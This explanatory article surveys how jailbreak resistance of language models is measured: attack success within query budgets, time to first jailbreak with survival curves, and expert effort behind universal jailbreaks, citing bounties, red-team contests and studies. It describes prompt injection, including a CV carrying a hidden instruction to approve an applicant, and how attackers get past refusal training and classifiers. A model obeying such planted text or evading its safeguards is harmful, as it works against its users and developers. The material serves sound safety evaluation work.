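# Measuring human jailbreakers of language models by queries, time and effort

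## Jailbreaks, human attackers and three ways to measure them

Companies that release large language models train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a chemical weapon or writing malware. A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to do what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Developers, government institutes and academics try to measure how well a model resists jailbreaks, but they measure different things. Some count the attacks that succeed within a fixed number of tries. Others measure how long a person takes to get a first success, or add up the skilled work that went into developing one method that succeeds on a whole set of harmful requests.

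The choice of measure matters most when the attacker is a person. Unlike a program, which can send a million inputs overnight, a person sends a few dozen, thinks between them, learns something from each refusal and eventually gives up.

Jailbreaks also differ in how much they unlock. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about the safeguards on one of the company's Claude models, sorts them into three grades. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the developer blocked only out of caution. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets one specific dangerous behaviour and little else. A universal jailbreak is one method that works across a whole set of harmful requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK government's AI Security Institute, Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe, in contrast to a single toxic remark. Developers worry about universal jailbreaks because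 a novice who wants to build a weapon needs help with many separate steps and can't check the answers, so one lucky reply is of little use (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025).

Prompt injection is a related attack in which a third party plants text that makes a model act against its user's wishes. The injection is indirect when the text is in data the model reads, such as an email or a web page. Britain's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV so that the recruiter's model approves the application. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre also uses the term "direct prompt injection" for instructions that the attacker types into the chat, which overlaps with jailbreaking. Prompt injection is relevant to measuring human jailbreakers because many recent competitions are about it, and their organisers score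 attackers in much the same way.

### What the attacker is up against

The oldest safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model itself to decline harmful requests. Many developers now add classifiers, separate and usually smaller models that monitor the conversation. In the system that Sharma and colleagues describe, an input classifier checks the user's message. An output classifier scores the answer token by token (a token is a word or part of one) as the model produces it, and can stop it partway through. Because some answers look harmless on their own, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the message that prompted it.

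Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests and allow harmful ones. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these requests a safety margin. An attacker who gets one of them past the classifiers has achieved a minor jailbreak, bypassing a safeguard without obtaining anything dangerous.

Other defences act on the account rather than the message. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists efforts to detect and ban malicious users and to block attacks that are spreading online. If every suspicious message brings the attacker closer to a ban, sending 40 messages puts the account at real risk, whereas in a test without bans it takes only the time to type them.

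### Deciding that an attack succeeded

Every measure in this field depends on a judge. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as a function that takes a request and a response and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. The judge may be a person, a program that looks for set phrases, or another language model. It only approximates the tester's actual criterion, such as whether a response breaks the developer's policy.

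Its errors feed straight into the result. Write α for the true share of successful attacks, TPR for the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR for the share of failures that it wrongly flags as successes. The measured rate is then, on average,

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Suppose a judge catches 80% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 5% of failed ones. If 10% of attacks on a model truly succeed, the measured rate is 12.5%. If only 2% succeed, the measured rate is 6.5%, and about three quarters of that is false alarms. The more attacks a model resists, the more its measured rate depends on the judge. Long attacks make this worse because they give the judge more failures to misjudge. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of failures has roughly a one-in-three chance of flagging at least one among 40, if its errors are independent.

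Answers to dangerous technical questions vary in completeness, which a yes-or-no verdict doesn't show. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the threshold for counting an answer as a success. Sharma and colleagues have a language model write a rubric for each question, listing the details that a full answer would contain. A grader counts how many of these details appear in the attacker's answer and compares the score with that of a model without safeguards. One of their thresholds is half the unguarded model's level of detail, and a stricter one is a similar level of detail. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a test of commercial models by the research group FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) require that the answer comply, address the attacker's actual goal and contain at least half of the harmful content in the rubric. They also had people label 600 responses to check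 the automated verdicts.

### Static, adaptive and automated attacks

A static attack is a fixed prompt or set of prompts that the attacker reuses without adjusting it to the target. An adaptive attacker revises the attack in response to the target's behaviour or the design of its defence. Timm and colleagues call adaptive methods "dynamic" and distinguish them from static ones by whether they use feedback from the target. By this criterion, an attack is still static if a language model rewrites a prompt once without seeing the target's reply, or if the attacker sends a scripted follow-up message regardless of the reply.

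An attacker can be automated without being adaptive, or adaptive without being automated. An automated attacker is a program or model that writes, tests and revises attacks without a person choosing each one. Many programs adapt to every reply. Attacks designed by people can be static, as in the FAR.AI test, where an experienced red-teamer (a person who attacks a system with permission to find its weaknesses) specified 500 attacks by hand and the testers then ran them unchanged.

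### Where the data on human attackers come from

Nobody has a good record of what criminals type into language models, so the evidence comes mostly from people invited to attack the models, under three kinds of arrangement.

Bug bounties pay outsiders for flaws they report. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people through HackerOne, a platform for such programmes, set them ten harmful questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 depending on how many they got answered. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt to get answers to all ten of its questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the list to five questions. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) then made the scheme permanent and private. Participants apply, sign a non-disclosure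 agreement and can earn $50,000 for a universal jailbreak. Bounty participants are selected and motivated, and they have little reason to report a single harmful answer when nearly all the money is for a universal method, though OpenAI may pay smaller sums for partial successes.

In a competition, many people attempt the same scenarios, each a test case with a target system and a goal. Their results can therefore be compared, which a bounty rarely allows. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, describes the Arena, a public platform run by Gray Swan. Its autumn 2026 contest in indirect prompt injection had $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, with new scenarios every week. The rules require a human participant to drive each AI agent under test. The entrants are a mixed group, and the best performer on the original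 Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne.

Crowd-sourced games attract more casual players. In a typical game, the model guards a secret password and the player tries to persuade it to reveal the password, with stronger defences at each level. Success is easy to judge because the player either gets the password or doesn't. But extracting a password is quite unlike requesting weapons advice, and players can quit after five minutes.

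### One attacker, three measurements

A hypothetical attacker has a list of ten harmful requests. She sends a model 40 queries over three hours, then stops. Her 12th query gets a harmful answer to one of the requests, but she gets no other harmful answers and never finds a method that works on all ten.

A tester who counts queries sets a query budget, the number of inputs an attacker may send before the attack counts as failed. Suppose an attacker sends 40 queries while working through a list of 10 requests, and succeeds once. She fails with a budget of 10 queries but succeeds with a budget of 12. Her attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful, depends on what the tester divides by. It is 1 in 40, or 2.5%, per query and 1 in 10 per request. Per person it is 100%, because she is the only person in the sample and she succeeded at least once. A common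 version is ASR@k, the share of requests or scenarios that attackers break at least once within k queries. If the budget covers her whole list, her ASR@10 is zero and her ASR@40 is 10%.

The time to first jailbreak runs from her first attempt to her first success, which is about 50 minutes if she spaced her queries evenly. It excludes the remaining two hours, in which she made no progress.

The expert effort behind a universal jailbreak is the number of hours of skilled human work spent finding it, including thinking and tool building. Three hours were not enough for her, so her result should be recorded as "more than three hours". Statisticians call this a censored attempt because it ended before success, so only a lower limit is known. A tester who drops her from the average because she never finished will make the model look easier to break than it is. If she isn't skilled, her three hours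 are weak evidence of how long an expert would need.

So two newspapers could both be right if one reported that attackers jailbroke the model within an hour and the other reported that it resisted them all afternoon.

### Two axes

The measures differ in the unit of cost and in the target, meaning what the attacker has to obtain before the counting stops.

| Measure | Unit of cost | Target | The invented attacker |
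|---|---|---|---|
| ASR@k | Queries | One harmful answer per request | 0% at 10 queries, 10% at 40 |
| Time to first jailbreak | Time | One harmful answer | About 50 minutes |
| Expert effort behind a universal jailbreak | Skilled work | A reusable method | More than 3 hours |

One unit can easily change without the others. If a program sends the same 40 queries in two minutes, the query count is unchanged but the time is much shorter. A colleague who studies the defence for a week and then succeeds on her twelfth query looks identical to the invented attacker in a table of queries. Davies, who measures attacks by time throughout the talk, calls time to attack a "pretty rough metric". Money is another possible measure, and Timm and colleagues estimate the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak.

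Studies that use the same unit can still set different targets. Cunningham and colleagues divide the number of "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that get answers to more than five of eight target questions, by the number of queries. They also report the hours participants said they had spent. OpenAI's 2025 bounty offered $25,000 for a single prompt that cleared all ten questions and $10,000 to a team that needed several prompts. The threshold for calling a method "universal" also varies. Timm and colleagues require it to work on more than 75% of requests in at least one domain, while Sharma and colleagues require "the vast majority".

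Anthropic aims to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Its draft scale for jailbreak severity scores how easily someone can obtain a technique separately from how much work it takes to use once they have it. For example, a universal jailbreak may take weeks to discover but only a minute for the next person to copy.

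### Between the average and the worst case

Average-case testing measures how often typical inputs get past a model's safeguards. A tester might collect a thousand harmful requests in ordinary wording, send each one once and count the harmful answers. Worst-case testing is meant to find out whether any input gets past the safeguards. A single success shows that one does, but no number of failed attempts can rule it out. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. If that is right, the worst-case result is the same for every model and can't be used to rank them.

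A measure with a budget falls between the average case and the worst case. It records whether an attacker finds a failure within a given amount of searching, counted in queries, minutes or hours of skilled work. A test with a single ordinary query is close to the average case. Each extra query gives the attacker another chance and moves the measure towards the worst case, without ever reaching it. Chouldechova and colleagues warn against comparing a rate from one try with a rate from the best of many, which they liken to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

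An attacker's success within a given budget also depends on skill. Forty queries from a practised red-teamer, who looks for clues in each refusal, may come closer to the worst case than thousands of random rewordings.

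## The case for counting queries

To count queries, a tester needs only a log of every input, reply and judge's verdict. Anyone can use the log to work out how many requests the attacker succeeded on within 10 queries or within 100. The result doesn't change if the attacker types slowly or takes breaks, and another laboratory can repeat the test by sending the same number of inputs under the same rules. With an automated attacker, the test costs little. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) spent $9 testing OpenAI's GPT-4o with up to 100 queries per request.

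Query counts are also useful to developers, who can ban an account after a set number of suspicious messages. If jailbreakers succeed on few harmful requests within 20 queries but on most within 200, a ban after 20 suspicious messages is a valuable defense.

### From one query to k

Suppose that one query on request i succeeds with probability pᵢ, and that every further query on it is an independent draw with the same chance. One query fails with probability 1 − pᵢ, so k queries all fail with probability (1 − pᵢ)^k. The request therefore falls at least once with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k. ASR@k is the mean of this quantity over all the requests on the list:

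ASR@k = mean over i of [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k].

At k = 1, ASR@k is the mean of the pᵢ, which is the average case. As k grows, (1 − pᵢ)^k shrinks towards 0 for every request with pᵢ > 0 and stays at 1 for requests with pᵢ = 0. ASR@k therefore rises towards the share of requests for which an attack can succeed.

Two hypothetical models show why the value of k matters. With model A, a single query has a 1% chance of succeeding on any given request. With model B, a single query has a 10% chance of succeeding on one request in ten and no chance on the rest.

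| Queries per request (k) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| 40 | 33% | 9.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10% |

The whole curve is more useful than any single point on it. A test with one query per request can't distinguish the models. A patient attacker gets nearly everything on the list from model A but never more than a tenth of it from model B. However, the requests that do work on model B take 10 queries on average, compared with 100 for any request on model A, so an attacker who wants one of those would prefer to attack model B.

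Real defences can differ in the same way. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two defences on Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, with 100 queries on each of 100 harmful requests. One defence, in which the model itself checks the request, stopped 99.8% of queries, and the other, a separate classifier, stopped 95.6%. About 20 times as many queries got past the classifier, but the attacker broke 10 requests at least once under the classifier and 12 under the self-check. The successful queries were concentrated on a few requests under the classifier and spread more thinly under the self-check.

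### Estimating the curve from a log

A tester never observes pᵢ, only that c out of n trials on a request succeeded. The obvious estimate puts c/n in place of pᵢ, but for k above 1 it comes out too low on average. For model A, with 100 trials per request, it would average 47% at k = 100, when the true figure is 63%. An unbiased estimate, available for any k up to n, is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

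where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k trials that contain only failures. Subtracting it from 1 leaves the share with at least one success. With 10 trials, 2 successes and k = 3, there are 120 possible sets, 56 of them contain only failures, and the estimate is 53%. The tester then averages over requests. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, credit the estimator to Chen and colleagues (2021).

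A log with 100 trials per request gives the whole curve from k = 1 to k = 100, provided the trials are different attempts. Zhang and colleagues found that one of their own tests had sent the same prompt every time to a model whose randomness they had switched off. Its 100 trials therefore repeated a single attempt, although every stored reply looked normal. They now recommend counting the distinct replies.

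The far end of the curve still can't be measured. After 100 failures in a row on a request, the true chance of success per query could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence.

### A scale between average and worst case

People who test image classifiers had to choose between the average and the worst case before language models made the question pressing. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, note the complaint that worst-case tests dwell too much on the extreme while average-case tests aren't demanding enough, and suspect that most people want something in the middle. They take a classifier's loss ℓ, a measure of how wrong it is, on an image with a random alteration δ, and summarise it as

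(E[ℓ(δ)^q])^(1/q),

where E is the average over alterations. At q = 1 this is the average loss. As q goes to infinity it approaches the largest loss that any alteration produces. Values in between give extra weight to bad alterations without letting a single freak one decide the score.

ASR@k rests on the same idea but uses a different formula. For a yes-or-no outcome with success probability p, the measure based on q equals p^(1/q), while ASR@k, the chance of at least one success in k queries, equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. Both equal p when q and k are 1, and rise towards 1 as q and k grow. The advantage of k is that it is the number of messages someone sends, whereas nobody can say what q would be for a particular attacker.

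Rice and colleagues' argument against relying on the worst case applies well to jailbreaks. If alterations to an image come from a bell curve, the worst one can lie arbitrarily far from the original, so the worst-case score means little. A chat box that accepts any text has much the same problem. They also point out that plain random sampling estimates their measure badly at high q, because rare alterations with large losses dominate it. Estimates of ASR@k at large k have a similar weakness, since they depend on the requests for which jailbreaks almost never succeed.

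### How success grows with more samples

Hughes and colleagues measured success at very large budgets, on models that are now old. Their program resubmits a request with random variations until a reply counts as harmful or the budget runs out. They tested it on 159 harmful requests. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of them when asked once in plain wording. The program got harmful replies to 41% within 100 samples and 78% within 10,000.

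For most models the results roughly fitted a power law,

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b),

where N is the number of samples and a and b are constants fitted to each model. When ASR is high, −log(ASR) is close to the share of requests that still hold out. The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply a b of about 0.28, which means that every tenfold increase in samples cuts −log(ASR) nearly in half. The attacker pays ten times as much for each step and gains less from it.

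Hughes and colleagues used this regularity to predict final success rates from results up to 1,000 samples. Their predictions, for budgets up to ten times larger, had an average error of 4.6 percentage points. Their forecasts were consistently too low for the models that turned out weakest.

A power law is surprising because a request that succeeds with probability p on each query survives k queries with probability (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially. Schaeffer and colleagues reanalyzed the same data and found that individual requests did behave exponentially. The average falls more slowly because a few requests have a tiny p and survive much longer than the rest. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved, under mild conditions, that a power law with exponent b appears exactly when the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). The exception, Meta's Llama 3 8B, is consistent with this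 explanation. Every request succeeded within the query budget, so the model had no tail of requests with a tiny p, and its success rate rose faster than a power law.

This gives testers a way to forecast from small samples. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the values of p follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They estimate its parameter α, which governs the number of stubborn requests, and extend the curve from n queries to N:

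ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

If 40% of requests succeed within 100 queries and α is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 queries is about 70%. In tests, the method predicted ASR@1000 from 100 samples with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

Such forecasts deserve less trust the further they reach. A forecast ten times beyond the data has some evidence behind it, but one a thousand times beyond depends almost entirely on the assumed curve. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows a clean power law. Other researchers had reported that the power law gives way to an exponential at large N, which *Escaping Alignment* attributes to the small lists of requests in those tests. This is mathematically plausible, because on a finite list the hardest breakable request is eventually the only one left, and its chance of surviving shrinks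 exponentially as N grows.

### Budget curves from 2026

Newer tests use far smaller budgets because their automated attackers revise each attempt in response to the last. Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026), in *ContextualJailbreak*, made up to 100 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests against four open models. Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnose Before You Refine*, used budgets of 5 to 40 queries on 100 requests and included closed models.

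Developers publish such figures too. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, gives success rates for prompt injection by number of attempts (k). The figures come from a test in which the model operates a computer through its graphical interface. Anthropic has released several models since, but the figures show how much k matters for a commercial product.

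| Source | Target | Success by budget |
|---|---|---|
| Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues | gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI, open) | 40% at 10, 74% at 50, 90% at 100 |
| Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues | gpt-oss-20B (OpenAI, open) | 76% at 10, 96% at 50, 100% at 100 |
| Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B (Meta, open) | 96% at 10, 100% at 50 |
| Tan and colleagues | Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | 14% at 5, 19% at 10, 31% at 40 |
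| Tan and colleagues | Five open models, average | 84.4% at 10, 86.8% at 40 |
| VentureBeat, prompt injection | Claude Opus 4.6, no added safeguards | 17.8% at 1, 78.6% at 200 |

Attackers jailbreak weak models almost immediately, so extra queries add little, but success against stronger models depends heavily on the query budget. A cap of 10 attempts would have cut the attacker's success rate on gpt-oss-120B from 90% to 40% but made almost no difference on Llama 3.1 70B. A tester who reported only the success rate at 100 attempts would conclude that all the open models in the table are about equally weak.

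The single-attempt success rate for Opus 4.6 is a poor guide to success over many attempts. If every attempt in every scenario had the same independent 17.8% chance, 20 attempts would succeed 98% of the time, but only 78.6% of attacks had succeeded after 200. Either some scenarios are much harder than others or repeated attempts tend to fail together, and in both cases extrapolating from the single-attempt rate would badly overstate the danger. Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered the success rate at 200 attempts to 57.1%. In a constrained coding environment, none of the 200 attempts succeeded, but the chance per attempt could still be as high as about 1.5%.

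### People learn between attempts

The algebra so far treats every query as having the same chance of success. This works reasonably well for a program that scrambles a request at random, but it poorly describes a person who reads each refusal and changes her approach.

The measure itself can cope with learning. Write hⱼ for the chance that query j succeeds given that all the earlier ones failed. The chance of success within k queries is then

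1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₖ),

whether or not the queries are independent. Suppose that someone starts with a 1% chance and gains one percentage point with every failure. She succeeds within 10 queries 43% of the time, compared with 9.6% for an attacker who stays at 1%. A tester who counts the requests broken by the tenth query will measure this correctly without knowing anything about how she learns.

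The estimator fails for people who learn as they go, because it ignores the order of the trials. If a person breaks a request on the 12th of 40 queries, the formula gives 25% for k = 10, since a random ten of the 40 queries would include the successful one a quarter of the time. But if she needed the 11 refusals to work out what to try, she had no chance of succeeding within ten queries. Tests of people must therefore keep the queries in order. They also need many participants, because nobody can forget what she has learned and start again. This removes much of the cost advantage, which applies mainly to automated attackers.

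Group averages can also hide learning. Skilled attackers and easy requests drop out of the count first, so the success rate per query can fall over time even if everyone still trying is getting better.

A harder problem is that an attacker can learn which attacks work before the count begins. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with a fixed library of 30 known attacks and at most five attempts per request. In random order, the attacks succeeded on 5% of requests at the first attempt and 19% within five. The same attacks succeeded on 36% and 77% when they were sorted by how often they had worked on a separate set of requests. A program that started without this record, but chose attacks using its results on earlier requests, reached 40% and 64%.

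So the same 30 attacks with the same budget can look four times as dangerous, depending on what the attacker already knows. A defender of query counts can answer that this is a good reason to hold the budget, k, fixed, because the gap between two attackers then measures how much their knowledge helps. This works when the tester reports who the attackers were and what they had seen beforehand. Without that information, an ASR@5 could come from a lucky beginner or from an expert's usual performance.

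### What counts as one query

Someone who holds four ten-message conversations and submits the best one to a competition has made 40 queries, four attempts or one submission, depending on the unit counted. Each count is legitimate, but ASR@4 means something different under each.

Published tests also differ in what they count as one attempt. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues count each call to the target as one attempt, even when its input contains several turns of dialogue. The notation is also unreliable, because their "ASR@4" is the share of requests that produced a harm score of at least 4 out of 5, not a success rate over four queries.

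Counting queries to the target model misses some of the work in an attack. An automated attacker may use other models to write its prompts and grade the replies, and a person may practise on a different model first. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that two attacks with the same number of responses from the target can still use very different amounts of computation.

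They also found that the ranking of attacks can depend on the query budget. On the open model Vicuna-7B, an attack called DeepInception scored 32% with one response per request, while a rewriting attack scored 64% with up to 25. When they allowed each attack at most five responses per request, DeepInception scored 66% and rewriting 16%. The change also reduced the number of separate searches in the rewriting attack, so the budget may not explain the whole reversal. Feng and colleagues saw a similar crossover on GPT-4.1-mini, where the attack that did worse with one attempt was ahead by the 15th.

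Good records would solve most of these problems. A log of every message lets anyone count messages, conversations or submissions later, but a tester who stored only the submissions can't recover the rest. Nguyen and colleagues recommend publishing success against budget as a curve, together with the stopping rule and any calls to other models. Crossovers like these support publishing the curve, because a single success rate doesn't show that the ranking depends on k.

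### Judges and lists of requests

An attack's measured success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack. Nguyen and colleagues graded one family of attacks on 150 pairs of request and model. Its success rate was 96.0%, the highest of the eight attacks tested, when a program counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7%, the lowest, when a language model looked for specific and convincing content. When they read the final replies from one of the models, they found that 31 of 50 only restated the request.

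False alarms add up over a long attack. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of replies at random would give a perfectly safe model an ASR@100 of 63%, the same as model A. Correcting for this takes fairly little work, because a person has to read only the flagged replies. Hughes and colleagues did this for every apparent success. However, their program had sometimes stopped searching at a false alarm, which made a few models look as if they had reached a limit.

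The curve also depends on how harmful a reply must be to count as a success. For gpt-oss-120B, Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues report a success rate of 90% at 100 attempts when a nearly complete set of harmful instructions counts, and 72% when only a detailed guide that a novice could follow counts. Zhang and colleagues report a much larger drop for Llama 3.1 8B, from 67 broken requests out of 100 to 24, when they count only replies with operationally useful detail.

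ASR@k also depends on the list of requests. With 10 queries per request, Tan and colleagues' attack succeeded on an average of 84.4% of the requests in one public list and 95.2% of those in another, across the same five open models. ASR@k is an average over whatever requests the tester chose, so neither figure is the attack's true success rate. For the same reason, Feng and colleagues warn that their fitted parameters may not hold for a different set of requests.

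These are good reasons to distrust comparisons between papers, and Chouldechova and colleagues reject many of them on similar grounds. They are weaker reasons to prefer a different measure, since the alternatives also depend on a judge and a list of requests. Counting queries at least makes it easy to check how much of an attack's success comes from repetition alone, because a tester can send the same requests in plain wording with the same budget and judge. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B each of 50 plain requests 100 times. With one try per request, none succeeded under any of their three judges. With 100 tries, the strictest judge counted half the requests as successful, and a person reading the responses informally put the figure at about 42%. An attack that scores 50% on that model with 100 queries may therefore be no better than repeating the plain requests.

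Zhang and colleagues compare their own results only within a single round of testing. After correcting an error in their code, they repeated one test twice, and their jailbreaks succeeded on 61 and 59 requests, compared with 67 originally.

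## The case for timing the first jailbreak

A query log leaves out most of an attacker's work. It shows four queries both for someone who spends half an hour reading about the model's defences before her fourth message and for someone who gets lucky after four quick guesses. Timing them would show the difference. Everyone who attacks a model by hand also has to spend time doing it.

Time also lets researchers compare attackers who work in different ways. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which tests defences against both people and programs, warns that an attempt by a person uses very different resources from an attempt by a program. A program may make far more attempts than a person and still finish sooner. Developers can also use the times directly. If most attackers need three hours, a team that reviews suspicious accounts every hour has a good chance of catching them before they succeed.

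### Survival curves and people who give up

Censored attempts, which end before a success, can't go into an ordinary average. Medical researchers use survival analysis to handle the same problem with patients who leave a trial early. For jailbreaks, "survival" means the attacker hasn't succeeded yet.

Let T be the time to first jailbreak in minutes. The survival curve S(t) is the probability that T is longer than t, or the share of attackers who would still be without a jailbreak after t minutes. The hazard hₜ is the chance of success in minute t for someone who has had none so far. The two are linked by

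S(t) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₜ),

which is the formula for attackers who learn between queries, with minutes in place of queries. A constant hazard of 1% per minute leaves 55% of attackers unsuccessful after one hour and 30% after two. The hazard rises if people learn as they go and falls if they run out of ideas.

The standard way to estimate the curve when some people give up is the Kaplan-Meier estimate. At each time when somebody succeeds, count the n people who were still trying just before and the d who succeeded, and multiply the running total by 1 − d/n. Here it is for five invented attackers, two of whom quit:

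| Minute | Event | Still trying just before | Estimated share yet to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ana succeeds | 5 | 80% |
| 20 | Ben gives up | 4 | 80% |
| 25 | Chloe succeeds | 3 | 53% |
| 60 | Dev succeeds | 2 | 27% |
| 90 | Ella gives up | 1 | 27% |

Ben's attempt is censored, so he counts among the people still trying until minute 20 and then drops out of the calculation. The estimated median is 60 minutes, when the curve first falls below half. A tester who ignored Ben and Ella would report a median of 25 minutes. A tester who assumed they could never succeed would report that 60% of attackers succeed within an hour, while the Kaplan-Meier estimate is 73%.

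Five people are far too few for a real test. The usual 95% confidence interval around that 73% runs from about 31% to 99%.

A cruder summary divides the attackers' total time by their number of successes. The five attackers spent 205 minutes and succeeded three times, which is about 68 minutes per success. This figure also includes the time of those who quit, and it estimates the average time to a first jailbreak if the hazard is constant.

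### Timing people before and after chatbots

Researchers were timing human attackers before chatbots became common. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid online workers to fool models that judge whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. Workers received a passage and a target answer, then wrote statements until the model got one wrong or they ran out of tries. Other people checked that the model was wrong. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model using the examples collected so far and repeated the process.

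| Round | Tries per verified error (mean / median) | Seconds per verified error (mean / median) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 / 2 | 199 / 125 |
| 2 | 6.4 / 4 | 355 / 189 |
| 3, all texts | 6.4 / 4 | 284 / 157 |
| 3, Wikipedia texts only | 7.4 / 5 | 337 / 190 |

Nie and colleagues treat both columns, average tries and average time, as measures of how good the model is. The columns agree between rounds 1 and 2, although the limit also rose from five tries to ten, so longer attempts could be recorded. But between rounds 2 and 3, on Wikipedia texts, the source used in every round, the average number of tries rose by 16% while the average time fell by 5%. Workers spent about 56 seconds per try in round 2 and 46 in round 3. Perhaps they had become quicker with practice, in which case the times partly reflect the workers rather than the model.

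In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured time more carefully. Their classifier was meant to block any story continuation in which a character gets hurt. Contractors rewrote violent passages until the classifier passed them as safe, and other contractors checked that someone still got hurt. The researchers then compared the original classifier with one trained on earlier successful attacks.

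| Contractors' method | Original classifier | After training on attacks |
|---|---|---|
| With an editing tool that suggests words | 13 minutes per success (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

The brackets hold 95% confidence intervals. Training on attacks roughly doubled the time attackers needed with either method. Ordinary testing on randomly drawn passages showed no difference, with each classifier letting through two of 2,447 violent examples. This contrast is probably the best evidence for timing attackers.

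Contractors clocked in to work, and the page clocked them out after five minutes without activity. Each day the researchers assigned them a classifier at random without telling them which it was. For the main comparison, Ziegler and colleagues divided the total time, including time spent on abandoned passages, by the number of successes. This gives an average time per success, which differs from the time to first success because a contractor who has found one trick can use it again. Against the better classifiers, contractors tended to submit borderline injuries, so the doubling may understate how much longer a serious failure would take. But members of the research team found more serious failures with other approaches, so the contractors' times may not hold for other attackers.

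The same division works for recent attacks on language models. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tests a prompt-injection defence that turns text into an image before the model reads it. Seven expert red-teamers spent 144 hours and submitted 2,894 attacks, 386 of which succeeded against at least one model, either as normal text or as an image. Each success therefore took an average of about 22 minutes, 7.5 attacks and $52. These averages cover several targets, so they don't show how long it takes to break any one of them.

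### Survival analysis with automated attackers

Most newer work that uses survival analysis replaces minutes with a count of attempts. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) count how many replies a model generates before the first unsafe one. If every reply is unsafe with the same independent chance p, the average wait is 1/p, which contains the same information as the success rate. The wait is more useful when the chance changes between attempts, and they give jailbreaking as an example. Their method predicts a lower bound on this wait for each prompt, such as a number of replies that will all be safe with 90% probability.

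*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) explicitly treats an attack as a wait for the first jailbreak. Its automated attacker tries to get AI agents, which are models that can use software tools, to carry out harmful tasks. It tries up to ten strategies on each of 176 prompts, with up to ten messages per strategy. If all ten strategies fail, the prompt is censored. Because all censoring happens at the same point, the Kaplan-Meier curve gives the same result as ASR@k, counted in strategies instead of queries. The two differ only when attackers stop at different points, as people do.

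They summarise each curve by adding up the share of prompts broken after one strategy, after two, and so on up to ten. A model scores 10 if the first strategy always works and 0 if no strategy ever does. If the first strategy breaks half the prompts and no later strategy breaks the rest, the score is 5. If the same half break only at the tenth strategy, the score is 0.5, although the success rate within ten strategies is 50% in both cases.

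Survival analysis can also separate the effect of one factor from the difficulty of the task. Talokar and colleagues estimate a hazard ratio for each language, the factor by which attacking in that language multiplies the English hazard for the same task. For Urdu attacks on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the 95% interval is 1.18 to 2.08, so Urdu probably makes that model easier to jailbreak. For Telugu attacks on the open model Qwen3-Next, the interval is 0.44 to 0.74, so jailbreaks probably take longer in Telugu, but the main reason seems to be that the model used its tools badly in that language. We therefore can't tell from the time alone whether a model is well defended or incompetent.

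*Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies similar methods to conversations of up to eight turns, with the model becoming inconsistent as the event. The median time to inconsistency was 4.2 turns in the conversations with the most accumulated drift and "7.8+" in those with the least. The plus sign marks censoring, because many of the conversations with the least drift reached the end of the test without a failure.

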